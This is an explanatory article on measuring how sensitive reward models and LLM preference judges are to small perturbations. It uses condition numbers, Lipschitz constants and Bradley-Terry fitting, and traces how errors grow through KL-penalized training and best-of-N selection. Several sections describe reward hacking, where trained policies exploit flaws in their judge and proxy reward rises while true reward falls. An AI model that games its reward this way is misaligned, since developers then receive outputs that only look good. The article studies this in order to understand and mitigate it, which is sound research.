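# Measuring how sensitive reward models and preference judges are to small perturbations

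## Reward models, preference judges and the condition number

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number scoring the response's quality. A preference judge, or LLM judge, is a large language model (LLM) that receives grading instructions along with the text and writes a grade or names the better of two responses. Developers use both to train language models and to choose among their answers, because human raters cannot keep up with the number of responses that training produces.

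Insubstantial changes to the input sometimes change these scores and verdicts. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a leading reward model reverses its preference between two responses after a few words of the input change but the meaning stays the same. Numerical analysis, the branch of mathematics concerned with computing from inexact numbers, describes this kind of sensitivity with the condition number, the largest factor by which a problem magnifies a small error in its input. In a passage that opens *On the Condition of Numerical Problems and the Numbers that Measure It*, Gauss had already observed that the small errors in printed logarithm tables could in special cases grow so much that one had to give up an otherwise superior method.

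### Training a reward model on comparisons

Most training data for reward models consist of comparisons: an annotator, human or AI, sees a prompt with two responses and picks one. The Bradley-Terry model turns these picks into scores. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, starts from the assumption that every response has a hidden strength p greater than zero and that A beats B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as e raised to the power of a score r gives

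P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and r(A) − r(B) is the margin. The chance that the annotator picks A is 50% at a margin of 0, 73% at a margin of 1, and above 99% at a margin of 5.

To build the network, developers usually take a pretrained language model, remove the layer that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and attach a small linear layer that converts the model's last internal vector into one number. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives sizes from 350 million to 70 billion parameters. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss, −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), over all the comparisons. The loss on a pair is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, and it shrinks towards zero as the chosen response's score rises above the rejected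 one's.

This loss depends only on margins. Adding the same constant to every score changes no probability, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the stronger result that the constant may differ from prompt to prompt. A score of 12 therefore has no meaning by itself, and the training data do not determine whether a 12 on one prompt is better than a 9 on another.

The comparisons also contain errors. Annotators work under time pressure and from ambiguous instructions, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that two reasonable annotators may disagree, or that one may reward a confident tone in a wrong answer. The comparisons do not fully determine the reward for kinds of text they do not cover.

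### How a preference judge produces a verdict

An LLM judge writes its verdict as text, so it needs no scoring layer. Lambert reproduces a well-known judging prompt from MT-Bench, a chat evaluation. The prompt contains the user's question, two answers, and instructions to disregard the answers' length and order, explain briefly, and then give a verdict of A, B or tie in a fixed format. Software then extracts the verdict. Other judges grade an answer on a scale or compare it with a reference solution.

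Early judges were general-purpose models with a carefully written prompt. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes how developers later trained models specifically for judging, most recently with reinforcement learning. It describes these judges as more accurate than reward models that output only a number, but Lambert finds that they tend to score lower on reward-model benchmarks.

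Measuring sensitivity depends on the form of the output. A reward model's score can change by a small amount, such as 0.003, while a judge's verdict of A, B or tie either changes or stays the same. A judge also generates its text by random sampling, so two identical calls may give different verdicts. Setting the sampling temperature, which controls the randomness, to zero reduces this variation.

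### Using scores to select and to train

The simplest use of a score is best-of-N, in which a developer samples N responses from a language model and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning uses scores to train the model. The model being trained, called the policy when treated as a probability distribution over responses, generates answers, and the reward model or judge scores them. The training algorithm subtracts a baseline from each score, often the average score of several responses to the same prompt. The result is called the advantage. The update makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Many developers add a KL penalty, weighted by β, for moving the policy away from a frozen reference copy.

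The score is a proxy reward, a stand-in for the true reward, which is the quality that developers want but cannot measure directly. Reward hacking is optimization that raises the proxy reward while the true reward stalls or falls. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) says that a high proxy reward typically accompanies genuine quality early in training, but later the policy produces unfamiliar kinds of text, where superficial features dominate the score.

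*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows this rise and fall exactly in a small numerical model. The policy chooses among a few possible outputs and starts with an average true reward of 0.3085. One proxy overrates poor outputs that are initially rare. Optimizing the distribution against this proxy first raises the true reward to about 0.666, then lowers it to 0.398. Selecting the top-scoring sample raises it to about 0.680, then lowers it towards 0.100. A second proxy has its largest error on an output that is already common, and both methods then lower the true reward from the start. The largest gap between proxy and true reward is 0.9 in both cases, so the damage depends on how likely the starting policy is to produce the output with the largest error, as well as on the size of that error.

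The same failure occurs in real training runs. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on school mathematics with an LLM judge. The true reward collapsed even though the judge was given the correct answers. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) found that policies can learn to exploit flaws in the judge used to train them.

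### Condition numbers, errors and Lipschitz constants

Numerical analysts treat a problem as a function f that takes an input x to an answer f(x). The absolute condition number is the largest ratio of output change to input change, in the limit of very small changes. For a smooth function of one variable, it equals |f′(x)|, the steepness of the curve. The relative condition number is the same ratio for percentage changes, and for such a function it equals |x f′(x) / f(x)|. If it is 100, a 0.1% error in the input can become an error of about 10% in the answer. A problem with a large condition number is called ill-conditioned, though no fixed threshold separates large from small. Higham (2020) explains in *What Is a Condition Number?* that the number depends on the problem, the particular input and how size is measured.

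The forward error of a computed answer is its distance from the true answer. The backward error is the smallest change to the input that would make the computed answer exactly right. Suppose someone computes the square root of 2 as 1.4. The forward error is about 1%, and the backward error is 2%, because 1.4 is the exact square root of 1.96. Higham's *What Is Backward Error?* (2020) gives the rule of thumb that the forward error is at most about the condition number times the backward error. The relative condition number of the square root is 1/2, so the rule gives a limit of about 1% here, which matches the forward error.

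A large forward error can come from the problem or from the method. An ill-conditioned problem magnifies input errors whichever method is used. An unstable algorithm adds errors beyond those the conditioning explains, and Higham's *What is Numerical Stability?* (2020) treats stability as a property of the algorithm. For example, the standard quadratic formula can be unstable. When one root is much closer to zero than the other, the formula computes it by subtracting two nearly equal numbers and loses most of the correct digits, even though the root itself is not sensitive to the coefficients. Computing the root farther from zero first, then getting the other by division, avoids this loss.

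For reward models, the distinction is between a sensitive function and an inaccurate computation. If a score jumps when someone paraphrases the response, the learned function is steep there, and exact arithmetic would not remove the jump. A jump that appears when the same text is run in a different batch is an error introduced by the computation. Disagreement between identical calls to a judge with random sampling is neither, because the input has not changed and the randomness is deliberate.

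Condition numbers describe the worst case, and the small steps that change an ill-conditioned function a lot may be rare. If a score depends linearly on a vector of 4,096 numbers, a step in a random direction typically moves the score only 1/64 as far as an equally long step in the steepest direction. Average sensitivity is more informative for accidental changes such as typos. Low average sensitivity is less reassuring when a policy trains against the score, because optimization favors high-scoring responses, including those with mistakenly high scores that random sampling would seldom find.

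A condition number describes sensitivity at a single input, while a Lipschitz constant describes it over a whole region. The Lipschitz constant is the smallest K for which ‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ K‖u − v‖ for every pair of inputs u and v in the region. It is global if the region contains all possible inputs, and local if the region contains only inputs near a given one. For a smooth function with one output on a convex region, K equals the largest gradient norm in that region (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*). As the region shrinks to a point, the local constant approaches the absolute condition number at that point.

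Luo and colleagues show that the logistic function in the Bradley-Terry model has a global Lipschitz constant of 1/4, correcting earlier work that gave 1. The slope reaches 1/4 only at a margin of 0 and falls to about 0.007 near a margin of 5. A change of 0.1 in the margin therefore moves the predicted preference by up to 2.5 percentage points when two responses are closely matched, but by less than 0.1 percentage points when the margin is near 5.

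### A margin of 0.01

Subtracting nearby numbers is the standard example of an ill-conditioned problem. The textbook chapter *Problems and conditioning* adds 1.0000 to −1.0012, each known to five digits, and gets −0.0012, which has only two significant digits. When a and b may each be off by up to the same percentage, the relative condition number of a − b is (|a| + |b|) / |a − b|. If a reward model scores response A at 12.31 and response B at 12.30, the condition number of the difference is (12.31 + 12.30) / 0.01, or about 2,460.

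An error of 0.1% in each score can thus add up to nearly two and a half times the margin. If A's score is 0.1% too high and B's is 0.1% too low, the correct scores are about 12.298 and 12.312, and B should have won. The error in the margin comes from the two scores, not from the subtraction, which a computer can do without any rounding.

How much the reversal matters depends on how the scores are used. The Bradley-Terry probability that A is preferred falls only from 50.2% to 49.6%, but best-of-2 selection returns a different response. That change matters little if the two responses are about equally good, but a lot if one of them contains a serious mistake that the scores don't reflect.

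The figure of 2,460, however, depends on where the scores' zero is set, and Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero. Subtracting 12 from every score puts the two responses at 0.31 and 0.30, with the same margin and preference probability, but lowers the condition number to 61. Adding 1,000 instead raises it above 200,000. Expressing a change as a percentage of such a score is therefore as meaningless as saying that 20 °C is twice as warm as 10 °C.

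A better measure is the ratio |margin| / s, where s is the standard deviation of the margin over the perturbations of interest. This ratio stays the same when someone shifts or rescales all the scores. If the margin is 0.01 and each score carries independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, then s is about 0.014, the ratio is 0.7, and the noise reverses the preference about 24% of the time. With noise of 0.001, the ratio is 7 and reversals practically never happen. The standard deviation has to be measured on the margin rather than on the individual scores, because a perturbation that raises both scores by 0.5 leaves the margin unchanged. Shifting all the scores can still affect rounding error, because the gaps between the numbers a computer can store widen as the numbers grow.

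### Three maps in which errors can grow

Between the annotators' comparisons and a finished policy, errors pass through three maps:

- **Comparisons to fitted reward.** Changing some labels, or drawing a different sample of pairs, gives different weights and so a different scoring function.
- **Text to score.** With the weights fixed, a change of wording, format or arithmetic changes the number that comes out.
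- **Score to policy.** Changed scores alter the advantages in training, or the response that best-of-N selects.

*Problems and conditioning* states that the condition numbers of successive functions in such a chain multiply. For Lipschitz constants, the product is only an upper bound. Two steps that each magnify errors tenfold can magnify them a hundredfold together, but they may do much less, because the errors from the first step may not point in the direction to which the second is most sensitive. Low sensitivity in one map also doesn't imply low sensitivity in another. For example, a scoring function that hardly reacts to paraphrases might still have been quite different with another group of annotators.

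### Which changes to a text count as small

Every definition above divides by the size of the input change, but text has no natural measure of that size. The smallest edit is a single character, so the limit as the change shrinks to zero is undefined. The vectors that represent tokens inside the network can change by arbitrarily small amounts, but most points between those vectors do not correspond to any text.

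The obvious ways to measure the distance between two texts also give conflicting results. Inserting "not" into "you can take this with alcohol" adds one word and should change the score a lot, while a full paraphrase may change nearly every word and should barely affect the score. Replacing a Latin "e" with the identical-looking Cyrillic letter is invisible to a reader but changes the network's input. Ackermann and colleagues base a theory of reward hacking on the assumption that the true reward changes only gradually with the distance between responses, but they acknowledge that such a distance is hard to define for language models. They suggest measuring it between a model's internal vectors, which may be close together for texts with similar meanings. The measured sensitivity would then depend on which model produced the vectors.

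Wu and colleagues compile 28 transformations, including typos, added quotation marks and machine paraphrases, and expect each one to leave the ranking of two responses unchanged. They mostly do not measure the distance between the original and transformed text, but they do use a numerical cut-off for some automatic rewrites, keeping only those with a similarity of at least 0.7 to the original, according to a sentence-encoding model. Exact equivalence is hard to preserve. For example, ten quotation marks on either side of an answer do not change its meaning but might justify a lower mark for style. Wu and colleagues therefore apply such an edit to both responses and check mainly whether their order changes, since a loss of style should affect both equally.

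Low sensitivity alone does not make a reward model good. A model that gave every response the same score would have a Lipschitz constant of zero but would be useless. Tests with meaning-preserving edits therefore need to be paired with tests whose edits change the meaning and should change the score.

With an LLM judge, one must also decide what counts as input. Higham asks whether the 3 and the 2 in the function cos(3x² + 2) are fixed constants or data that may contain errors. The judge's grading instructions can likewise be treated as fixed or as part of the input. Rewording the instructions tests the sensitivity of a different function than rewording the response does, even with the same judge.

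## From human comparisons to a fitted reward: when small data errors grow

Some of the comparisons used to fit a reward model may be mislabeled, the sample of pairs may be unrepresentative, and people may not choose in the way the Bradley-Terry model assumes. How much these errors grow depends largely on which responses the annotators compared and how one-sided the results were.

### Predicting one preference from two others

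No data set contains every possible comparison. Suppose annotators have compared response i with response k, and k with response j, but never i with j. The Bradley-Terry model still predicts the missing result, because the margin between i and j is the sum of the other two margins. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, work out how much this prediction moves when the two known probabilities move slightly. If i beats k with probability a, and k beats j with probability b, then

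P(i preferred to j) = ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)),

and the derivative of this prediction with respect to a is

b(1 − b) / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))².

The paper's example sets a = 0.99 and b = 0.02, so i and j both beat k almost every time. The predicted chance that i beats j is 67%, and its derivative with respect to a is about 22. Raising a by about one percentage point, to 0.9999, increases the prediction to 99.5%, while lowering a by the same amount, to 0.9801, reduces it to 50%. (The paper prints 0.96 for the first case, but its formula gives 0.995.)

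The source of the magnification is easier to see in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which in the Bradley-Terry model is the margin itself. In the example, the log-odds are 4.60 for a and −3.89 for b, and they add up to 0.70, the margin between i and j. The magnification comes from converting probabilities into margins, not from adding the margins. The slope of that conversion is 1 / (p(1 − p)), which is 4 at p = 0.5, about 101 at 0.99 and about 10,001 at 0.9999, and has no upper limit.

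Turning the summed margin back into a probability usually cancels this effect. If i beats k 99% of the time and k beats j 98% of the time, the margins add up to 8.49, where the logistic curve is nearly flat, and the derivative is only 0.02. The prediction is fragile when two large margins of opposite sign nearly cancel. For example, two strong chess players may both beat a beginner almost every time, but those games show little about which of the two is stronger.

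Xu and Kankanhalli define the M-sensitive region as the set of pairs (a, b) where the derivative exceeds M. For any M above 1, the region occupies two opposite corners of the square of possible values. In one corner, b is below 1 / (1 + M) and a is close to 1. In the other, b is close to 1 and a is close to 0. With b = 0.02, the derivative exceeds 20 once a passes about 0.988. By their area formula, the region covers 7.4% of the square for M = 2 but only 0.3% for M = 10. These percentages are calculated as if all values of a and b were equally common. A data set with many comparisons between good and obviously bad responses would fall into the corners more often.

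With a finite number of annotators, a single label can have the same effect. Suppose that i beats k in 99 of 100 comparisons, and j beats k in 98 of 100. Switching one label from i to k lowers the predicted chance that i beats j from 67% to 50%. Switching k's only win over i to a loss instead makes the best-fitting margin between them infinite, because i then never loses to k. For a pair that splits 50–50, switching one label moves the fitted margin by only 0.04.

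Xu and Kankanhalli also looked for this sensitivity in trained language models. They generated data sets of comparisons among three animals. The first animal beat the second in 99% of their comparisons, and the second beat the third in anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on the data set. No comparison paired the first with the third. They trained Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each data set with DPO, a method that trains a language model directly on comparisons without a separate reward model, and asked each resulting model 200 times which of two animals it preferred. Comparatively small changes in the data were enough to move the answers from almost never choosing an animal to almost always choosing it.

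This supports the formula only loosely. Some of the large swings fell outside the sensitive regions, which Xu and Kankanhalli suspect was due to the models' existing biases and difficulties in optimization. The data sets also differed in steps of five percentage points, and the formula predicts that most of the change happens within the first step, where the preference for the first animal over the third climbs from 0% to 84%.

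Xu and Kankanhalli suggest two remedies. Developers can weaken near-certain preferences, which makes the fit more stable but less faithful to the annotators. Developers can instead collect rankings of three or more responses, for which Xu and Kankanhalli prove that the sensitive region is smaller. Part of that improvement may come from how sensitivity is measured, because any particular ranking of many responses has a low probability, and absolute changes in that probability are small too.

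### Features that the comparisons barely cover

A reward network does not learn a separate score for each response. It computes scores from shared features, so a comparison of two responses also affects the scores of others. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse a simplified version in which the score is θ · φ. Here φ is a vector of d fixed features of the prompt and response, such as the network's last internal vector, and θ is a vector of weights. Training chooses the weights θ̂ that make the observed comparisons most likely, which is maximum likelihood estimation. If θ* denotes the true weights, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

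‖θ̂ − θ*‖ ≤ C √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB² ),

where the norm on the left is the covariance norm for the matrix Σ + λI. The symbols have the following meanings:

- n is the number of comparisons. Quadrupling it halves the statistical part of the error, while more features (a larger d) increase it.
- B is an upper limit on the length of θ, and L, which enters through γ, is an upper limit on the length of φ.
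- γ is the slope of the logistic function at a margin of LB. This slope falls quickly as the margin grows, so the bound is weak when near-certain preferences are possible.
- Σ is the average of xxᵀ over the comparisons, where x is the difference between the feature vectors of the two responses.
- λ is a small positive number that keeps the norm meaningful in directions without any data, at a cost of λB².
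- C is a constant that does not depend on the data.

When λ is zero, the covariance norm of a vector v is √(vᵀΣv). For the error in the weights, this norm equals the root-mean-square error of the predicted margins over the pairs annotators compared. The bound therefore limits the typical error on pairs like those in the data, but may allow much larger errors on other pairs.

For example, suppose a model has two features and is fitted to 10,000 comparisons. In 9,999 of them, the two responses differ by 1 in the first feature only, and in the remaining one they differ by 1 in the second feature only. The eigenvalues of Σ are then the mean squared differences in each feature, about 1 and 0.0001. If the bound on the covariance norm is 0.1, the first weight is off by at most about 0.1, but the second may be off by 0.1 / √0.0001 = 10. For a new pair of responses that differ by 1 in the second feature,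 the model's margin could be +5 when the true margin is −5.

The condition number of Σ, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue, is about 10,000, and its square root, about 100, is the ratio between the two limits. Collecting a million comparisons with the same mix would reduce the second limit from 10 to 1. Adding just 99 comparisons of responses that differ in the second feature would reduce it about as much. Zhu and colleagues therefore suggest that a learner that can choose its comparisons should pick pairs whose feature difference the earlier data cover poorly.

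### Why pessimism helps the policy but not the estimate

Errors in poorly covered directions do the most harm when a policy picks the response with the highest fitted score, because overestimated responses are more likely to be picked. Zhu and colleagues prove that this can happen when the reward is fitted by maximum likelihood. They construct a problem with four possible responses in which picking the highest fitted score loses at least 0.1 of true reward on average, for any number of comparisons above one.

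Their remedy, pessimism, is to subtract from each score the largest error the bound allows and then pick the response with the highest result. In the two-feature example, the penalty is 0.1 points for a response that differs from a reference response by 1 in the first feature, and 10 points for one that differs by 1 in the second. In the four-response problem, the loss from pessimistic choices shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

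Pessimism improves the policy by steering it away from responses whose scores have little support in the data, but it does not make θ̂ more accurate. It works well only if the data cover the best response. Otherwise, the penalty also greatly lowers the best response's score, and the policy may favor a worse one.

The penalty also depends on the reference response. Comparisons determine only differences between scores, so measuring a response's features from zero can produce an enormous penalty even when the data cover the difference between that response and the alternatives well. Zhu and colleagues recommend using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference. They also note that the exact method may not work for a neural network. Their analysis still gives a reason to use a KL penalty, since the data are usually denser near the policy's starting point.

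### Wrong assumptions about how people choose

Zhu and colleagues' bound assumes that people choose exactly as the Bradley-Terry model describes. Two groups have studied what happens when a model of human choice is slightly wrong, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Both studied inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from a person's actions instead of from comparisons. Work in that field usually makes an assumption similar to the Bradley-Terry model, that the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value, so people mostly choose well but sometimes make mistakes.

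Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, first show that, for any data set from a task with continuous actions, a person's behaviour can be as close as desired to the assumed model in every situation while their true reward parameters are far from the inferred ones. The squared error in the inferred parameters is more than half the largest squared distance between any two allowed parameter settings, so it can be arbitrarily large if the parameters are unbounded.

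The construction gives the person a strange bias at exactly the actions in the data. In one example, an action is a number between 0 and 1. The person favours a tiny interval around the recorded action by a factor of a billion, but only if the reward parameter is below 0.001. The recorded action is then strong evidence that the parameter is that small, and a learner unaware of the bias misses this evidence. Hong and colleagues consider such a case unlikely in practice.

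Their positive result needs two assumptions. Under the person's real behaviour, a single setting of the reward parameters must fit the data best. The probabilities must also be strongly log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the reward parameters, curves downward at a rate of at least some constant c > 0. Then

average squared parameter error ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence,

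where the KL divergence measures how far the assumed choice probabilities are from the real ones. The squared error is thus at most proportional to the divergence. Reducing the divergence a hundredfold reduces the limit on the parameter error itself tenfold.

The second assumption is hard to satisfy for comparisons. In a linear Bradley-Terry model, a single comparison gives curvature only along the difference x between its two feature vectors. The log-probability is flat in every direction perpendicular to x, so the assumption fails for individual comparisons when there are two or more parameters. Averaging over a varied data set restores some curvature, but no more than a quarter of the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. In the two-feature example this limit is 0.000025, so the factor 2/c would be at least 80,000.

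Hong and colleagues tested the positive result in simple navigation tasks and in the video game Lunar Lander. The simulated players underestimated randomness, valued later rewards too little, misjudged the lander's engines or were still learning the game. The researchers also trained a policy to imitate 10 people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash the lander too early. As the assumed model came closer to this policy, the inferred reward became more accurate, and no small error in the model produced a large error in the reward. But each task had only one unknown reward parameter, such as the position of the landing pad, so the experiments could not show the errors that arise when data cover some directions much better than others.

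*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) concludes that very mild errors in the assumed model can cause very large errors in the reward. It proves that no continuous model of behaviour, including the usual one, can guarantee even a roughly correct reward when real behaviour deviates slightly from it. Any error in the assumed effects of actions, or in the assumed discount rate, which sets how much less people value later rewards, also rules out such a guarantee. An error in the assumed randomness of people's choices is harmless because it only rescales the reward.

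Both conclusions can hold because the two groups measure reward errors differently. Hong and colleagues use the squared distance between parameters. Skalse and Abate use a STARC distance, which compares how two rewards rank all possible policies and ignores the rewards' overall size. Under the usual model, a person choosing between two actions picks the first 50.025% of the time if it is better by 0.001, and 49.975% of the time if it is worse by 0.001. A deviation of 0.05 percentage points therefore reverses the inferred ranking, which is the largest possible error in STARC distance, although the inferred reward difference is off by only 0.002. This error is small if the scale of the reward is meaningful, since picking the wrong action loses only 0.001 in reward, but the inference has failed completely if only the ranking is meaningful.

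The two groups also allow different sets of rewards. Suppose a reward is changed by adding a bonus for entering a state, multiplied by the discount rate, and subtracting the full bonus for leaving it. This doesn't change anyone's behaviour if they use that discount rate. With a rate of 0.98 and a bonus of 1,000, the two terms cancel out over time. If the learner assumes a rate of 0.99, a difference of 10 remains each time the person enters the state, and a larger bonus can make this difference arbitrarily large. Hong and colleagues' assumptions exclude such cases because they don't allow two different parameter settings to produce identical behaviour.

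Skalse and Abate object that most real problems do not have a unique best-fitting reward, and that Hong and colleagues do not establish when strong log-concavity holds. They also acknowledge that restricting the set of possible rewards might avoid some of their own negative results. The positive bounds can also be weak in practice. For example, with five possible actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount rates of 0.98 and 0.99, Hong and colleagues' bound allows a KL divergence of 500, which rules out almost nothing.

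Experiments by Chan and colleagues fit both accounts. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), they found that wrong models of behaviour can produce large reward errors, and that these errors can shrink as the models improve.

The results about discount rates and the effects of actions do not apply to reward models for single responses, because annotators compare two complete answers to one prompt and there are no later states. A small error can still reverse the order of two responses whose true scores are almost the same.

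### Context that the reward model cannot observe

Annotators and users may also react to something missing from the text. For example, two people can send the same message with different goals, so the better reply may differ. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, analyse a learner that estimates such hidden states from the interaction history, using a learned model of how the states change and what observations they produce. Errors in this model lead to wrong beliefs about the hidden state, then to wrong features for each comparison and wrong reward weights.

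They first show that the expected error in the beliefs after t steps is at most the error added in a single step multiplied by (1 − αᵗ) / (1 − α), provided that α is below 1. If α is 0.5, the multiplier never exceeds 2, and if α is 0.9, it never exceeds 10. The value of α depends on two overlaps, each between 0 and 1:

α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ).

The overlap κ_P is large when the next hidden state depends little on the current one, and κ_Φ is large when different hidden states produce similar observations. If κ_Φ is 0.5, the result requires κ_P to be above 0.6. The result does not cover the ordinary case of a goal that stays fixed during a whole conversation, because κ_P is then 0 and α is at least 1. Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that their condition can be too strict when hidden states change nearly deterministically.

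Their bound on the reward weights extends that of Zhu and colleagues and has three parts. The statistical part shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons. The second part comes from the wrong beliefs, and the third from the regularization that keeps the calculation stable. With the regularization they choose, the sum of the second and third parts is roughly proportional to the square root of the belief error. Collecting more comparisons does not directly reduce this sum, and reducing it tenfold requires cutting the belief error about a hundredfold.

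Zolnouri and Cayci find the predicted behaviour in synthetic simulations, but the size of the bound has little practical meaning. For interactions of 10 steps with a reward of at most 1 per step, the bound uses the slope of the logistic function at a margin of 20, which alone multiplies the first two parts by about 485 million. Actual errors may be far smaller, and an upper bound does not prove that an error must remain after unlimited comparisons.

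### Fits that depend on which responses annotators see

Even with unlimited comparisons and no hidden context, the fitted reward can depend on how often each response appears in the data. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) prove in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that this happens whenever the Bradley-Terry model cannot reproduce people's preferences exactly. The best fit then matches each response's average win rate against the responses in the data, but not every individual comparison. Changing the mix of responses changes these averages, which changes the fitted reward.

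Suppose people prefer A to B 60% of the time, B to C 90% of the time, and A to C 70% of the time. These preferences rank A first, B second and C third, but no set of Bradley-Terry scores reproduces all three percentages. If the data contain 45% A, 45% B and 10% C, and pairs are drawn at random, the best fit predicts that A beats B 57% of the time. If the data instead contain 10% A, 10% B and 80% C, the prediction falls to 31%, and B gets the higher score even though people's preferences are the same. This happens because most comparisons now involve C, which B beats more often than A does.

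This matters for reward models because training changes the policy, and therefore the responses that annotators would see in a new round of comparisons. Munos and colleagues propose a model that takes both responses as input and predicts the preference directly. With enough data and capacity, such a model can learn all three percentages in the example, whatever the mix. It avoids the compromise of giving each response a single score, but it still needs data on the pairs it judges.

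They also show how a small change in the mix of annotators can reverse the best choice. Three groups compare responses X, Y and Z, and each group has a preference on only one pair: the first prefers Y to X, the second X to Z, and the third Z to Y. X gets the highest score if the first group is slightly smaller than the other two, and Y does if it is slightly larger. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, reducing the first group from 34.3% to 32.3% of the population moves X's fitted score minus Y's only from about −0.02 to 0.02. But a policy that always picks the highest-scoring response switches from Y to X.

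## From reward errors to the trained policy: how optimization magnifies them

With a KL penalty, a small change in the scores shifts the policy gradually instead of making it switch from one response to another. The penalty's weight β determines how large the shift is.

### The policy that a KL penalty produces

For a single prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the policy gives response y, π_ref(y) the probability under the reference policy, and r(y) the score. Training looks for the policy that maximizes

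(average score under π) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The solution multiplies each reference probability by an exponential of the score:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z.

Z is the sum of π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) over all responses, so the probabilities add up to 1. This policy maximizes the objective. Solving its formula for the score gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β ln Z, and substituting this into the objective gives β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only for identical distributions, so the maximum is at π = π*. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) gives the same formula and compares it with a more cautious alternative.

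Now suppose that errors change every score by at most ε. The term e^(r(y)/β) then changes by a factor between e^(−ε/β) and e^(ε/β). Z is a weighted sum of such terms, so it changes by a factor in the same range. In the worst case one rises while the other falls, and the log-probability of a response changes by at most

2ε/β.

With ε = 0.1 and β = 0.05, this limit is 4, so the odds of a response can change by a factor of up to e⁴, or about 55. A response that the policy would have given 0.1% of the time can rise to 5.2%, and one it would have given 50% of the time can rise to 98%.

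In the formula, the log-odds of response A over response B equal the reference policy's log-odds plus 1/β times the margin. The absolute condition number of the step from margin to log-odds is therefore 1/β, or 20 in this example. An error that raises all scores equally has no effect, because Z cancels it. β means little without the scale of the scores, since multiplying every score by 10 has the same effect as dividing β by 10.

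Reward errors can change the policy a lot without making it much worse. If every score is within ε of the true reward, the objective computed from the scores is at most ε too high for the selected policy and at most ε too low for the best policy. The selected policy therefore falls short of the best policy by at most 2ε on the true objective, whatever β is. For example, suppose two responses are equally good and the reference policy gives them equally often. Overrating one by 0.1 and underrating the other by 0.1 can make the policy give the overrated response 98% of the time, but the average true reward stays the same.

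These limits require every single error to be small, which the bounds for fitted reward models do not guarantee.

### Why optimization finds overrated responses

If positive and negative errors are equally common, they roughly cancel in the average score of many random responses, but not when a developer keeps only the highest-scoring response. Suppose all responses are equally good and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest score is then too high by about 1.5 on average among 10 responses, 2.5 among 100 and 3.2 among 1,000.

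A KL-penalized policy shows the same effect. Suppose true quality and error are independent and normally distributed under the reference policy, with standard deviations s_V and s_X. Multiplying probabilities by e^(r/β) raises the average quality by s_V²/β and the average error by s_X²/β. With s_X = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the average error rises from 0 to 0.2. If s_V = s_X, half of the increase in the score comes from error.

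Longer training does not average these errors out, because a fixed reward model makes the same error each time it scores the same response. An overrated response tends to receive a positive advantage, so it appears more often in later batches and is reinforced again. An underrated response becomes rarer, which leaves fewer samples from which the policy could recover it.

### Best-of-N with too many samples

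Best-of-N selection has no KL penalty, so any change that reorders the top scores changes the result. Even quantization can change which of 64 responses is selected. Huang and colleagues analyze how much true reward best-of-N selection loses. They measure the reward model's error by η, the root-mean-square difference between score and true reward over responses from the base policy, which generates the candidates.

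Their results also depend on coverage, or how often the base policy produces good responses. They choose a comparison policy with a high true reward and define its coverage coefficient C as the average of π_comparison(y) / π_base(y) over responses y drawn from the comparison policy. If the comparison policy always gives a response that the base policy gives 1% of the time, C is 100. The regret is the average true reward of the comparison policy minus that of the selected response.

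No method can avoid the dependence on coverage. Huang and colleagues prove that, for any selection method and any achievable C of at least 16, there is a problem on which the regret is at least η√C / 4. For best-of-N with rewards between 0 and 1 and a large enough N, they prove that the regret is at most a constant times

C ln(1/η) / N + η√N.

The first term shrinks with N because more samples are more likely to include a good response, and the second grows because they are also more likely to include a badly overrated one. Best-of-N can return a response only if it is among the N samples, so it makes any response at most N times as likely as the base policy does. The mean squared error of the selected responses is therefore at most Nη², so their root-mean-square error is at most η√N.

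A small example shows both effects. Suppose the base policy gives a good response 1% of the time, with a true reward and score both equal to 0.9. Once in 10,000 times, it gives a worthless response that the reward model scores 1. All its other responses have a true reward and score of 0. The reward model's root-mean-square error over the base policy's responses is only 0.01. The average true reward of best-of-N is 0.56 for N = 100 and 0.85 for N = 500, but it falls to 0.33 for N = 10,000 because the samples then usually include the overrated response.

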